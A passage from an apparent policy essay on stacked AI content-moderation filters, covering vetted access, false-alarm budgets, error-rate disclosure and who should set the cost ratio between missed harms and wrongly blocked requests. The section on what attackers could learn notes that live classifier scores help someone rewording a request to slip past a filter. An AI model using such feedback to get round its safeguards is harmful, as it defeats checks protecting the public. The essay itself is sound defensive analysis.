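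Vetting is also imperfect. Suppose 1 percent of requests are harmful, and a programme admits the senders of 90 percent of harmless requests and 30 percent of harmful ones. Then 0.34 percent of admitted users' requests are harmful. If missing a harmful request is 50 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the best threshold for admitted users is about 2.09, only moderately looser than the 1.73 for everyone.

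More thorough checks would justify a looser threshold, but they exclude people. OpenAI limits its life sciences programme to selected institutions with service agreements and reviews their biosafety and security controls. It acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. According to Anthropic's application form, *Cyber Use Case*, organisations that use its zero-data-retention option aren't currently eligible. A hospital that can't let a provider store its data might therefore have to accept the stricter filter. Providers could reduce the unfairness by publishing their criteria, answering within a fixed time and letting rejected applicants appeal.

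Some work in delegation theory supports such a hurdle. In the model by He and colleagues, the best rule offers a default decision, excludes the decisions just above it and allows a range of higher ones, with limits that the principal draws at random. An agent with a weak reason to depart from the default keeps it, while one with a strong reason chooses a higher decision. The effort of applying for vetted access could have a similar effect. The parallel is loose, because nobody in the model checks the agent's reasons and providers don't set their limits at random.

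### What the companies need to tell each other

Every arrangement that shares the choice depends on the provider and developer exchanging information. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) recommends that regulators require mechanisms for passing critical information along the supply chain and for letting people seek redress from the companies in it. For stacked filters, the most important information is each filter's operating point in each category, along with some idea of how correlated the filters are.

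Each block should also be labeled with the layer responsible. The developer can correct its own filter but can only report a mistake by the provider's filter. If the model itself refused, the developer may need to reword its instructions.

The provider should announce changes to its classifier before they take effect, report the false positive and false negative rates of the old and new versions on a fixed test set, and keep the old version available while developers retest.

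A shared test set would make these figures comparable. An outside organisation could hold the items, run them through both filters and report how often both were wrong. It could keep most of the items secret so that neither company could train its filter on them. A separate test set for each type of application would be better than a single large one, because the correlation between the filters' errors depends on the mix of content.

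The companies could also agree on a joint budget for false alarms. Suppose the nursing app can tolerate 255 blocked harmless requests in every 10,000, and the two filters' errors are independent. If one filter uses the whole budget, about 15 of the 100 harmful requests get through. If the filters split it equally, about 5 do. With separate budgets, neither company would have a reason to notice what the other was blocking.

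An equal split isn't always best, since one filter may be more accurate than the other. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) shows that a principal who delegates two decisions can do better by linking them than by capping each one separately. In its example, the best link is not a cap on the sum of the two decisions. A false-alarm budget is a reasonable starting point, but the companies would have to adjust it as they learned how their filters' errors overlap.

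End users need a way to appeal, and the developer is the natural company to receive complaints because it is the one they know. The developer can overrule its own filter but not the provider's, so it needs a way to pass on complaints about the provider's blocks and a deadline for the provider to reply. Many users won't appeal, so both companies should also check a random sample of blocked requests.

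### What attackers could learn

Anyone can open a developer account, so attackers can also get the information given to developers. The danger depends heavily on the kind of information. Live scores are the most useful to someone who keeps rewording a request, while a verdict without a score helps much less.

Disclosing an average miss rate helps attackers very little, since they could estimate it by sending a few dozen harmful requests. Disclosing rates for narrow topics is riskier.

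A provider can therefore disclose more about some categories than others. For self-harm, hate speech and fictional violence, it could publish the rates for every setting. OpenAI's free moderation service already goes further by returning live scores for these everyday harms. For biological weapons, the provider could publish one overall rate and show the details only to independent assessors. Developers can't adjust those filters, so they lose little by not seeing the details.

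When a provider discloses nothing, however, outsiders can't tell whether a filter is strict because the danger is great or because the filter is inaccurate.

### Whose values set the cost ratio

Even with better information about error rates, someone would still have to decide how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists face the same kind of decision. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist has to judge how much evidence is enough, which depends on the consequences of being wrong. For example, the claim that a drug contains no lethal ingredient needs stronger evidence than the claim that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

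*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) extends the argument to earlier stages of research, including how scientists classify ambiguous data and which assumptions they use to interpret it. Its main example is research on whether the pollutant dioxin causes cancer in laboratory animals. Countries that assumed a safe dose exists set dioxin limits about 100 times looser than countries that didn't.

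Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists should report probabilities and let others decide what to do. Isaac Levi objected that Rudner confused deciding what to believe with deciding how to act. Henschen (2021), in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, argues that Douglas and others have failed to answer either objection.

Even if Henschen is right about science, choosing a moderation threshold still involves values, because it is a decision about how to act. Applied to moderation, Jeffrey's proposal would have the provider report a calibrated probability and let someone else choose the cut-off. Values would still affect that probability, as Douglas's argument suggests. Before training or calibrating the classifier, people have to decide, for example, whether an exam question about a fatal dose counts as harmful.

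Douglas mainly argues that scientists must take responsibility for the consequences of their errors, partly because public officials never see many of the choices involved. This doesn't imply that the public should choose the threshold. The case for public input also needs the premise that people who bear the harm should have a say in how a company weighs it. That premise is easy to accept for stacked filters, because the people who bear the harm set neither threshold.

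A public body could set a range for the cost ratio in each category, much as screening committees weigh missed cancers against unnecessary procedures, and leave the companies to turn the range into thresholds. It would not need to choose a threshold or review every new model, because the range could stay the same when the classifier changed. This addresses the practical objections that the public can't evaluate classifiers and that consultation takes too long. If the body decided that the ratio for overdose questions lies between 20 and 100, a threshold of 1.76 in the running example would give a total cost at most about 11 percent higher than the best threshold for any ratio in that range.

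The body could hear from nurses, students and people who have survived suicide attempts about overdose questions. It would have to consider some of the evidence on biological weapons in private, but it could still publish the range and its reasons.
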